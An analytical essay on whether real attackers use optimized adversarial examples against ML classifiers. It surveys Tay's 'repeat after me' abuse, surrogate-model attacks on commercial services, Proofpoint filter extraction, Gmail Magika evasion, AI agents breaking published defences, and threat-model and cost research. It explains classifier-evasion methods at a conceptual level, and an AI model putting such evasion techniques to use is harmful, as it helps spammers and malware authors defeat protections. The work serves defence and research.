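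The common account that users taught Tay to be racist is incomplete, because users could also dictate its posts without Tay learning anything. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay and it would post the message that followed. It is unclear how many of the offensive messages came from repetition and how many from what Tay had picked up in earlier conversations.

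Neither method required an algorithm to search for an unusual input. Even a perfect conversational model would have repeated an insult if its designers had built it to repeat whatever users said. If it was also supposed to imitate the people it talked to, it would have done that task correctly by learning abusive language from abusive users.

However, a separate, accurate classifier that checked each message before Tay posted it could have stopped both the repeated insults and the learned ones. Users would then have had a reason to look for insults the classifier missed, so its resistance to adversarial examples would have started to matter.

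### When the easier routes close

If attackers ignore the classifier because they can get around it, blocking those workarounds should give them more reason to attack it. For example, a phisher whose cloaking stops working has to produce a page that the classifier mislabels.

One way to defeat cloaking is to inspect the page in the victim's own browser, where the phisher can't show the detector a different version. Chrome, which has about three billion users, does this. But a phisher can install Chrome too and privately test pages against its detector. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* describes how the system works, based on reading its source code and reverse-engineering it.

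On Facebook the effect is less direct, because a spammer has to pass every layer anyway, but better outer layers still make each attempt more expensive. Suppose a spammer can use each fake account for one post, an account costs $c$, and a share $p$ of his posts get past the content classifier. Each successful post then costs him $c/p$. If an optimized attack raised $p$ from 20% to 80%, it would save him about 38 cents per successful post with accounts at 10 cents each, and $18.75 if better detection of fake accounts pushed their price up to $5. An attack that cost $3,000 to develop would pay for itself after 8,000 successful posts at the lower account price and 160 at the higher one.

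This partly supports the counter-argument. Expensive accounts give the spammer a reason to work on evading the classifier, but not necessarily with an algorithm, since he would save just as much if a simple trick raised $p$ to 80%. They also give him more reason to imitate an ordinary user's behaviour and get past the activity layer.

Bursztein gives some evidence that attackers invest in beating classifiers. He describes an "explosion" of underground services that test files, as Scan4You did, or automatically disguise malicious documents. Some offer a warranty that the result will be undetectable. He concludes that attackers "actively optimize" their attacks, though he uses the phrase loosely enough to include testing by hand.

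He also writes that online services limited how often one account or network address could send them something, to slow down attackers who were testing their inputs. These limits became a major reason for the growth of forums that sell accounts and addresses, evidently because many attackers found it easier to buy more of them than to make do with fewer attempts.

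## Where optimized attacks worked, and when they pay

The attackers in Bursztein's account paid for test scans, disguised documents and extra accounts to get past a classifier, and could have spent that money on an optimized attack instead. Researchers have shown that such attacks work on commercial products, sometimes with very small changes or very little access. These results are the best argument against dismissing optimization, although they come from researchers, not criminals.

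### A copy trained on the target's answers

When Biggio and colleagues prepared attacks on a surrogate, they assumed that the attacker knew which features the detector used and its classifier type. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) dropped these assumptions and let the attacker see only the label that a remote model gives each image.

The researchers started with 100 or 150 pictures of handwritten digits, had the target label them, and trained a rough surrogate on the answers. They then made a slightly altered copy of each picture and asked for labels again. If $S_k$ is the set of pictures in round $k$, the next set is

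$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{\, x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(J(x)) : x \in S_k \,\}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small step and $J(x)$ is the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave to $x$. The new pictures lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which is where it most needs to know how the target behaves. Pictures of random noise didn't work, because the surrogate learned nothing useful from the target's labels for them.

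After six rounds, the researchers ran the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues on the surrogate and sent the altered digits to the target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. It got 84.2% of them wrong. When the researchers instead started training the surrogate on 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.7%, even though that surrogate recognized only 67% of ordinary digits.

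With 800 labels, the attacks succeeded 96.2% of the time against Amazon and 88.9% against Google. The number of labels normally doubles with each round, but the researchers slowed this growth by altering only a random sample of the pictures in later rounds. With this and one other refinement, the success rate against Google rose to 97.7% using 2,000 labels.

The services were commercial, but the models weren't anyone's product. The researchers had uploaded a standard set of digit images to their own accounts, and the companies' software had automatically trained a classifier on it. Nobody was using these classifiers to keep attackers out. Querying a digit classifier doesn't raise an alarm, whereas someone copying a phishing detector would have to send it many pages that it flags. The attack also changed each pixel by 30% of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable but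 was visible.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on a commercial product, Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data and which customers use as is. Other researchers computed collisions for Apple's image-matching system NeuralHash and designed road markings that mislead driver-assistance systems.

Papernot and colleagues also tested defences. Hiding the target's gradient didn't help, because the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient instead. Training the target on adversarial examples helped if they were as large as the attacker's. In a local test, this cut the success rate of the transferred attack to 1.3%, compared with 38.5% when the training examples were half as large as the attack.

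An attacker who has already broken into a company may not need a surrogate model. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes an exercise by a red team, a group that attacks an organization's systems with its permission. The team had the target model and its data, computed evasive inputs offline, checked them through an exposed interface and then used them against the production service. A criminal with the same access could do this too, but might find easier ways to profit from that access.

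### Proofpoint's scores

Proofpoint sells companies an email filter. In 2019, the filter's scores appeared in the headers of the messages it had processed. Mail programs normally hide these headers. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, the security researchers Pearce and Landers (2019) released code that uses such scores to build a copy of the filter. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a hacker conference.

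According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the researchers picked one of the scores, which usually ran from 1 to 999 with higher values for safer mail, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in a message. An algorithm then searched the network for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among those that scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that got past the real filter.

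A spammer could guess that "unsub" counts against a message, but would be unlikely to think of "tyson". The best words for attacking the maximum entropy filter that Lowd and Meek tested were also hard to guess but easy to find by searching. Proofpoint's scores made the search much easier. A score between 1 and 999 can carry as much information as ten yes-or-no verdicts, and an attacker could collect scores from ordinary mail without sending anything suspicious. Removing the scores from the headers would deny attackers this information.

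An algorithm picked out the words for the attack, and people wrote the emails. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes the attack as an adversarial example and confirms that the researchers bypassed the live system. Its entry gives no success rate, so we can't tell how much better the algorithm's words worked than a list taken from news articles.

The problem also has an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*. Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists its severity as 3.7, or low (INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020)). That seems reasonable, since the flaw only helps an email arrive and the email still has to deceive its reader.

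### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Gmail checks attachments in stages because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow. A fast scan first looks for known malware. Other software, including a Google neural network called Magika, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could make Magika send malware to the wrong scanner. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

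Magika was an unusually convenient target. Google had released it as open source, and a few test emails confirmed that Gmail used the same version, so an outsider could compute gradients on an exact copy. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end.

The team adapted other researchers' algorithm for computing jailbreaks. The algorithm uses the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries new values for them, keeps the one change that increases Magika's error most, and repeats. If the files no longer had to work, changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time on a sample of 1,130 files.

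Malware has to work, so the team next changed only bytes that other software ignores, such as comments in a PDF or the names of files inside a ZIP archive. With 13 changed bytes, the attack reached a 90% success rate on all seven file types tested. With no limit on the number of changes, it always succeeded.

These figures measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware got through Gmail. To test the whole system, the team used a single malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus scanners didn't detect it. They altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type software. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail seemed to send anything with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to another account they controlled. It still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the victim might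 first have to restore the ending.

The team found that keeping the production model private and releasing a different one, the most obvious defence, helps less than one might expect.

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Retrain the private model from a new random start | With 10 changed bytes, success fell from 90% to 35%, but recovered when the attacker trained more surrogates |
| Read different parts of the file | An attacker with enough surrogates still succeeded more than 90% of the time |
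| Train on adversarial examples | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, or below 90% in the strongest version |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | With 50 changed bytes and 512 surrogates, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time |

*Defences against attacks prepared on surrogates, from Nasr and colleagues.*

Google adopted the last one. Before the private model reads a file, the software applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes. This spreads the effect of a changed byte over others in a way that depends on the key. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes, but an attacker without the key can't tell what a given change will do to them. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the model uses, and even a few more rounds reduced its accuracy a lot. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. This defense doesn't protect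 against someone who has the key or can run a long search on the live system.

Nasr and colleagues present their attack as a case where a real adversary should use computed changes, because misleading Magika is easier than hiding malware from a specialized scanner. That is plausible for the version Google was using at the time, but it is less clear that the attacker needed a gradient. The team acknowledges that a malware author has little reason to keep the number of changes low. Nobody inspects the comments in a PDF, and most common formats leave more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes free to change. They also found that large numbers of random changes could fool even the defended model. With that much room, a malware author may be able to rely on random changes, like the spammer who pastes in twenty guessed words instead of computing the best three.

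### When optimization pays

All of these attacks worked, but unlike criminals, the people who ran them did not have to make a profit. Cormac Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* examines why many possible attacks never become common.

Suppose a simple trick already gets a certain share of attacks through, and an optimized attack would raise that share by $\Delta s$. Let $v$ be the value of a success to the attacker, $c$ the extra cost of each optimized use, $F$ the cost of building the attack, and $N$ the number of times he can use it before the defender fixes the weakness. Optimization pays when

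$$N\,(v\,\Delta s - c) > F$$

Suppose optimization raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, a success is worth $1, there is no extra cost per use, and the attack costs $20,000 to build. Each use brings in an extra 40 cents on average, so the attacker needs more than 50,000 uses to profit from optimizing.

| Change to the example | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000 |
| The simple trick already works 55% of the time | 400,000 |
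| Each success is worth $100 | 500 |
| Each optimized use costs an extra 30 cents | 200,000 |
| Each optimized use costs an extra 50 cents | It never pays |
| The attack costs $500 to build | 1,250 |

*Illustrative. Each row changes one thing in the example.*

The second row matters most for the history of evasion. An optimized attack is useful only to the extent that it improves on the best simple trick, and simple tricks have often worked very well. In the 2020 malware contest, the winners got all 50 files past every detector by embedding them in another program, so no optimized attack could have done better.

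In tests by Ji and colleagues, the transferred attack evaded phishing detectors less often than simple logo edits did, so a phisher would do worse with it even if it took no extra effort. Phishpedia missed 41% of the pages that used the transferred attack, 68% of those with a blurred logo and 82% of those with a recoloured one. The comparison changes if visitors notice the altered logos. The transferred attack would match blurring if each page that got through fooled about two-thirds more people, and would match recolouring if each fooled about twice as many.

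A spammer can use the same attack on an enormous number of emails, but each one earns very little. Suppose a delivered message earns him a tenth of a cent, and a copy of Proofpoint's filter would help him get an extra 10% of his messages through. A campaign of 10 million messages would then bring in $1,000 more. That might cover a few days of work if Proofpoint's headers supply the data and someone else has already published the code. It wouldn't cover much research, and he would have to start again if the filter learned to catch the words he used.

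The Gmail attack took little effort to prepare because the model was public. However, it required a file without its usual ending, which some victims would fail to open, so each file that gets through is worth less to the attacker. The attacker also needs malware that the first scan doesn't recognize.

A single attack can justify the whole cost if the prize is large enough. In the first example, one attempt pays if success is worth more than $50,000. The thieves who fooled the Chinese tax office's face check with deepfakes took $77 million. Such attackers make few attempts and have good reason to keep their methods quiet, so they would rarely turn up in a sample of mass-market phishing pages. By this rule, optimized attacks are worth looking for where targets are few and valuable, which is also where the public evidence is thinnest.

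Small attackers could share the cost. Suppose 100 phishers each expect to use an attack 1,000 times. Each would gain $400 in the example, far less than the $20,000 needed to build it, but a seller who charged each of them $300 would take in $30,000. Scan4You and the disguising services that Bursztein mentions show that criminals buy tools from specialists. However, a popular tool gives defenders more chances to discover it, which shortens its useful life for every customer.

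### Engineering costs

Optimization is only part of the cost of building an optimized attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a July 2022 Twitter discussion that began when an employee of the security company Sophos wrote that adversarial examples were not the company's primary concern. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, advised looking at cybercrime as a business. In his view, the optimization is less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious watermarks, or shared features that a defender could use to recognize them.

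If he is right, better algorithms make little difference to the attacker's decision. Suppose $18,000 of the $20,000 in the example pays for engineering and $2,000 for optimization. Free optimization would lower the break-even point only from 50,000 uses to 45,000. Varying the attack between uses has a bigger effect, because a defender who can recognize one copy of an attack can block the rest. An attack that always adds the same bytes may work only a few hundred times, however well an algorithm chose the bytes.

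Berlin also asked why Sophos should give priority to adversarial examples when so many common attacks already got past detectors. That is a sensible reason to work on common attacks first, but it doesn't show that optimized attacks would fail. It also reflects the situation in 2022. As defenders stop more of the common attacks, simple tricks succeed less often and attackers could gain more from optimization.

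The engineering argument applies to simple tricks too, which look easy largely because someone else has already found them. The strings that got malware past Cylance's product took skilled work to find but almost no effort to reuse, at least until the patch.

### Perturbations for protection

Some ordinary people use optimized perturbations through tools that don't require them to understand the optimization. Fawkes (2020) alters personal photos to interfere with face recognition, and Glaze and Nightshade alter artworks to interfere with image generators that learn from them.

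The tools fit the cost rule well. Their developers do the research once, and then anyone can apply the result to as many pictures as they like. The change also has to stay small, because an artist wants the public to see the work as she made it. A phisher can blur a logo and a spammer can add twenty words, but heavily blurring a painting would defeat the purpose of posting it. Simple tricks are therefore much less attractive here, and the limit on visible change that researchers usually assume does apply.

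Timing is a bigger problem for users of these tools than for phishers. A phishing page needs to work for only a few hours, and its author can replace it when it stops working. A protected picture may stay online for years, and its owner can't change copies that others have saved. Anyone who wants to train a model on it can wait for a better way to remove the perturbation, or try several and keep the one that works. If a tool protects pictures against this year's models, that is therefore weak evidence that it will protect them later. For the same reason, a large number of downloads would be evidence that people want protection, but wouldn't show that the tools provide it.

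### Computing a change once

An optimized attack takes less effort if the attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for every input. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) reduces this work to computing a tiny image filter, which anyone can then apply to any picture without further access to a model.

The filter works like the blurring and sharpening filters in photo software. It multiplies each pixel and its eight neighbours by nine weights and adds up the results. The attacker then adds this sum to the original pixel. The altered picture is $x' = x + x * k$, where $x$ is the original picture, $k$ is the filter and $*$ means computing the weighted sum at every pixel. An algorithm chooses the weights that cause the most errors on training pictures, with a penalty for large weights. In one such filter, scaled so that its largest weight has size 1, the pixel itself has a weight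 of −1, the four neighbours directly above, below and beside it have weights of about 0.8, and the four diagonal ones about −0.5. Before rounding, the weights add up to only 0.10, so the filter barely changes areas of even colour and mostly affects edges and texture. A colour picture needs one filter for each of its three channels, or 27 weights in total.

Warnecke and Rieck tested the method on three well-known networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In the main test, the typical change to a pixel was about 10% of the brightness range. A standard edge filter, which needs no training, fooled one of the networks on 27% of pictures. A filter computed from just 100 training pictures fooled it on 56%. Filters computed from 1,000 pictures doubled the success rate on one of the other networks and tripled it on the third.

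The filters also transferred well between networks. At the same strength, a filter computed on one network was 69% to 102% as successful as one computed on the target itself. With weaker changes, the lowest figure was 50%. Warnecke and Rieck suggest this is because a filter contains too few numbers to encode much that is specific to one model.

The difference between 27% and 56% gives a rough value of 29 percentage points for $\Delta s$. If each success were worth $1 and the filter cost $1,000 to produce, an attacker would break even after about 3,450 pictures. This estimate is probably too favorable to the attack. The experiment counted any wrong label as a success, including one breed of dog mistaken for another, whereas someone uploading a banned image needs the service to classify it as harmless. The three networks are also about a decade old, and nobody was using them to moderate content.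 The preprint reports overall success rates inconsistently, giving 30% to 80% in the abstract and 45% to 94% in the introduction.

Still, the work makes optimized attacks and simple tricks harder to tell apart. An uploader who copies the weights into an image editor is using trade knowledge, like a malware author who adds "/Linearized". If the filter became popular, investigators might find thousands of altered pictures and correctly conclude that no uploader had computed a gradient, even though the attack depended on someone having computed one.

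Every picture a fixed filter produces has the same watermark, which is the weakness Berlin pointed out. A service's owner can run the filter on training pictures and teach the model to recognize the results. The attacker would then need a new filter. That might be easy to make as well, but he would need a model to compute it on and a way to check that it works on the real service.

### Agents that write the attack

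If most of the effort in an optimized attack is engineering, software that does the engineering should make such attacks more worthwhile than a better algorithm would. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, which are language models that can run code, read the output and decide what to try next, could do this work.

The researchers collected 51 original, often messy implementations of published defences against adversarial images. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which experts had rewritten to be easy to analyze. The agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed limit so that the defended model misclassified them. The attack counted as successful if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

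The agent that did best on the real research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 11 of the 51 defences there, or about 21%, and 13 of the 24 course exercises. An agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but did worse on the research code.

Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps, so their results also show where the better agent failed.

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
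|---|---|
| Get the defended model to run in the required form | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute a useful gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

*Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Carlini and colleagues.*

The agent failed on 20 defences before computing anything because it couldn't get the code to work properly. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. This fits Berlin's view that engineering is the hard part. Once the one-step attack worked, adding more steps usually worked too.

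Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence and broke about 13% of the research defences, which is roughly $4 per defence broken. This excludes the time experts spent designing the agent. Language models have become much better at programming since early 2025, so the 21% is not an estimate of what agents can do now.

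If an agent cut the cost of the first example's attack from $20,000 to $500, the attacker would need 1,250 uses instead of 50,000. Many more criminals could reach that number. But the agents in the benchmark had the defence's code, a working model and unlimited attempts, and no live system could block them. An attacker trying to evade Facebook's classifier has none of this. Agents would help most against targets like the released version of Magika, where the attacker already has an exact copy and mainly lacks the skill or patience to use it. They could also help an attacker without a copy build and test a surrogate, but they wouldn't reduce what he loses when a query is flagged.

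Agents can also make simple tricks easier. A language model can rewrite a phishing page in hundreds of ways, change its layout and wording, and try different encodings. If this raises the success rate of simple tricks, attackers gain less from optimization. But they could still end up using optimization more, because an agent that writes many versions and keeps those that score lowest on a detector is already running an automated search, even if the person who started it asked only for a page that gets through.

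## What the evidence says about threat models in robustness research

Even if agents make optimized attacks easy, a defender has to decide which attacks to prepare for. Security researchers set this out in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most papers on robust models, which are supposed to be hard to mislead, use a threat model in which the attacker starts from a correctly classified input, such as a photograph, and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these restrictions in well over fifty papers on defences but could not find a real system whose attackers would have to follow them.

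### Five rules for what an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by the inputs they can use without defeating their own purpose.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match |
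| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that guards don't notice |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries certain content or does a certain job | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

*The five rules, from Gilmer and colleagues.*

A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, and a model compares his stream with the original. He has to show that particular match, so he can't start from other footage. But his viewers want him to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates make such changes, and some film a television screen. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a particular person must also use specific content, because the pictures must still clearly show that person. In this case, the viewers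 are neither helping the attacker nor trying to stop him.

In the disguise example, a group of people is banned from an area where cameras check every face and guards watch for odd behaviour and covered faces. The group can send any member in any disguise that passes for an ordinary face. The guards don't know what the banned people look like, so it doesn't matter how much a disguise changes the wearer's face.

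Spammers and malware authors have even more freedom because they can write the whole input from scratch. The phone thief doesn't need an input that looks normal, since nobody is watching, but he does have to build something physical to hold up to the camera.

Whether the attacker or the defender acts first also matters. If an attacker settles on a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the method and train the model to recognize them. The filters in Lowd and Meek's experiment recovered this way when they were retrained on padded spam. Research on robust models usually assumes that the defender acts first and that the model must withstand every later attack without being retrained. This assumption fits spam filtering poorly, because spammers and defenders both keep adapting.

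### Why few attackers need an invisible change

A change has to be invisible only if someone would compare the input with the original and stop the attack on noticing a difference. The boxing fans would notice but don't mind. A spam filter's users never see an original. People who receive a phishing page know the real logo but rarely have it next to the fake one, and the evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues collected had visibly blurred or cropped logos.

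Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that subtlety often helps an attacker, since it may let him deny what he did or use the attack for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still try a visible one or start from a different input.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reviews the examples other papers used to justify small perturbations. The most common was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because wind blows them over.

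Another paper proposed a licence plate that traffic cameras misread. A person would probably then look at the photograph, so the driver would do better with mud or a reflective spray, which also stops a person from reading the plate. Similarly, someone who wants to impersonate an employee at a guarded entrance needs a mask that convinces the guard, because patterned glasses fool only the face recognition system.

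The usual measures of the size of a change to an image don't capture how visible it is very well. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values a lot. A defence against small changes to each pixel may therefore not cover every invisible change.

I find this argument convincing for the cases they discuss, but their failure to find an example is weaker evidence than a survey of attacks would be. They describe their scenarios as sketches and don't claim to know the systems in detail. Artists who use Glaze need changes that viewers barely notice, so the constraint can arise in practice. But these artists are protecting their own pictures, and most research on robust models would help the people they want to keep out.

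### What 88 security papers studied

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticized machine-learning research. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at security research, checking all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021.

Of these papers, 89% studied only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and 63% used images in their experiments. Only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, although criminals have evaded detectors in these areas for decades. Researchers tested a real system in 20% of the papers, and 27% never mentioned economics.

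As Apruzzese and colleagues stress, these figures describe the field's priorities and don't show that any particular paper was wrong. Images are also relevant to security, since phishers copy logos and people upload banned pictures. The low share of papers that test real systems is harder to defend, because a team that builds its own target also decides what the attacker can see and how many attempts to allow, and those choices can determine whether the attack works.

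The papers often described these choices unclearly. Many use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model and "black-box" for one who doesn't, but they disagree on the details. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". One team wrote in a single sentence that its attacker had no access to the model and could query it.

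Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that a threat model state what the attacker knows about every component of a system, including the software that prepares inputs for the model, and exactly what output the attacker sees. They also recommend dropping the "box" terms and describing the attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero.

Apruzzese and colleagues also want researchers to estimate costs for both sides. A defender would judge how likely an attack is from what it costs and earns the attacker, multiply that likelihood by the possible damage, and compare the result with the price of a countermeasure. More than half of the papers tried to measure some kind of cost, but they often left out human work. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating this work from the time researchers spent writing the attack's code, which can be partly worked out from the code's version history.

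The third recommendation is for companies and academics to work together. Few companies will publish their detectors, but they could release rough diagrams of their systems or reward outsiders who find weaknesses. The last recommendation is for researchers to publish their code, as 51% of the papers did, and for their colleagues to treat mistakes in it as lessons. Critics found flaws in the testing platform DeepSec partly because its developers had released the code.

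A hospital example shows what the first two recommendations could change. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined a 2023 attack on software that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens a record without permission, then opens others as cover to make the first access look normal. The attack assumes full access to the detection model. When the attacker also knew the hospital's complete access log, all of the requests made as cover went undetected, but when the attacker knew only part of the log, 25% did.

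Even the partial version required the attacker to know of about 24,700 accesses a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 from his own work, and he might learn of more from colleagues, but nowhere near 24,000 more. Someone in the IT department could have the model and the logs, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers are too lenient with attacks like this one and too strict with defences, which have to withstand an attacker with unrestricted access to the model. As a result, a defence that would stop most realistic attackers may never be published.

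### What outsiders can reach

How unrealistic these assumptions are depends on how companies deploy their models. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can see and do. Participants answered anonymously between April and July 2023, and 201 completed the questionnaire.

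Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a gradient attack on the target requires. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private. The team also asked how many queries outsiders could make and compared the answers with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
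|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | |

*Query limits from Grosse and colleagues. Another 19.1% of participants did not answer. The attacks are 11 evasion methods that work without access to the model.*

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume attackers can do more than they really can. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and very few companies set their query limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries, and more than half of those set no limit. So the typical published attack is impossible against most of these systems but feasible against a substantial minority.

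About 7% of participants let outsiders submit inputs without seeing the model or its output. Such an attacker can't search by trial and error, so they have to rely on transfer or guesswork. Grosse and colleagues would like to see more research on this case.

The survey counts each system once, however many people depend on it, so Chrome's phishing detector would count the same as an internal tool at a company with ten employees. The 4.1% could therefore include some of the most valuable targets, though many of the models that outsiders can query are probably of no interest to a criminal. The figures also cover only third parties, and an employee or a client may be able to do more.

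### When a robust model is worth its errors

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues worked out when this is an acceptable price. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $A - z$ that of the robust one, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and their equation gives the robust model the same accuracy on attacks as on everything else. The two models then cost the same when

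$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

with the ordinary model on the left and the robust one on the right. If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to

$$z = pA$$

If a model is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, a robust version is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Few defences would pass this test, and Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies not build robust models.

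The result depends heavily on the assumption about costs, however. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation gives

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

| Share of attacks | Same cost | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

*Largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy. Calculated from the equation of Raff and colleagues.*

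Such differences in harm are realistic. Raff and colleagues give the example of software that approves loans. If it approves the wrong person by accident, the borrower may return the money voluntarily or the lender may recover it through the courts, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. An accidental error can also do more harm than an attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that blocking an important email is worse than letting one more advertisement through, so a defence that slightly reduces a spam filter's accuracy on wanted mail may do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

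The figure of 47.7 points corresponds to a robust model that is right only 47.3% of the time. Out of 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model makes 495 ordinary errors and lets through 100 attacks, each costing as much as 100 ordinary errors, for a total cost equal to 10,495 ordinary errors. The robust model makes about 5,220 ordinary errors and lets through about 53 attacks, for about the same total. If the model only has to say yes or no, tossing a coin would be cheaper than either, at 9,950. So when attacks are this expensive, almost any protection looks worthwhile, and the company can't use the equation to judge whether a robust model is a good one. Having a person check the largest loans might stop more fraud and cost far less.

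The share $p$ should also count only the attacks that the robust model stops and the ordinary one does not. Suppose attacks make up 1% of inputs, but only 2 in 100 attacks use small computed perturbations, and the two models do equally well against the other 98. At 100 times the cost, the largest acceptable loss drops from 47.7 points to 1.9. With equal costs, it is 0.02 points. The 2 in 100 figure is illustrative. Nobody knows the real proportion, but evidence from spam, malware and phishing suggests that it is small for mass-market crime.

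Training a robust model costs extra as well. If this adds $D$ to the bill and the company makes $N$ predictions before it has to retrain, the robust model pays for itself only when

$$N\,c_n\,(pA - z) > D$$

in the case of equal error costs. This is the defender's version of the rule for when an attacker should optimize. With $1 per error, a loss of half a point and an extra cost of $10,000, the company in the first example would need about 2.2 million predictions. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Apruzzese and colleagues mention newer methods that add much less, though they wonder whether these are also cheap to deploy.

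Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison between an undefended model and two robust ones. One of the robust models was the best choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the kind of perturbation it was trained to resist. The other was never the best choice, however often attackers were present.

They also argue that any loss of accuracy should count as a loss of security. An attacker can submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong, so he will succeed sooner against a robust model that makes more errors on such inputs.

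Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, explained his disagreement in a separate passage. In his view, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The one-step gradient attack produces errors predictably enough for an attacker to rely on it, even though such inputs are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Goodfellow thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. The break-even equation can account for his point about repeatable errors, because they attract more attacks and so raise $p$.

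### Secrecy and limited access

So far, these arguments have mostly favoured assuming weaker attackers in threat models. But although few outsiders can see a company's model today, the company shouldn't count on this lasting. An employee may leak the model, or the company may publish it, as Google did with Magika. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a long tradition in computer security, dating from Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, of designing systems to stay secure even if their enemies learn how they work.

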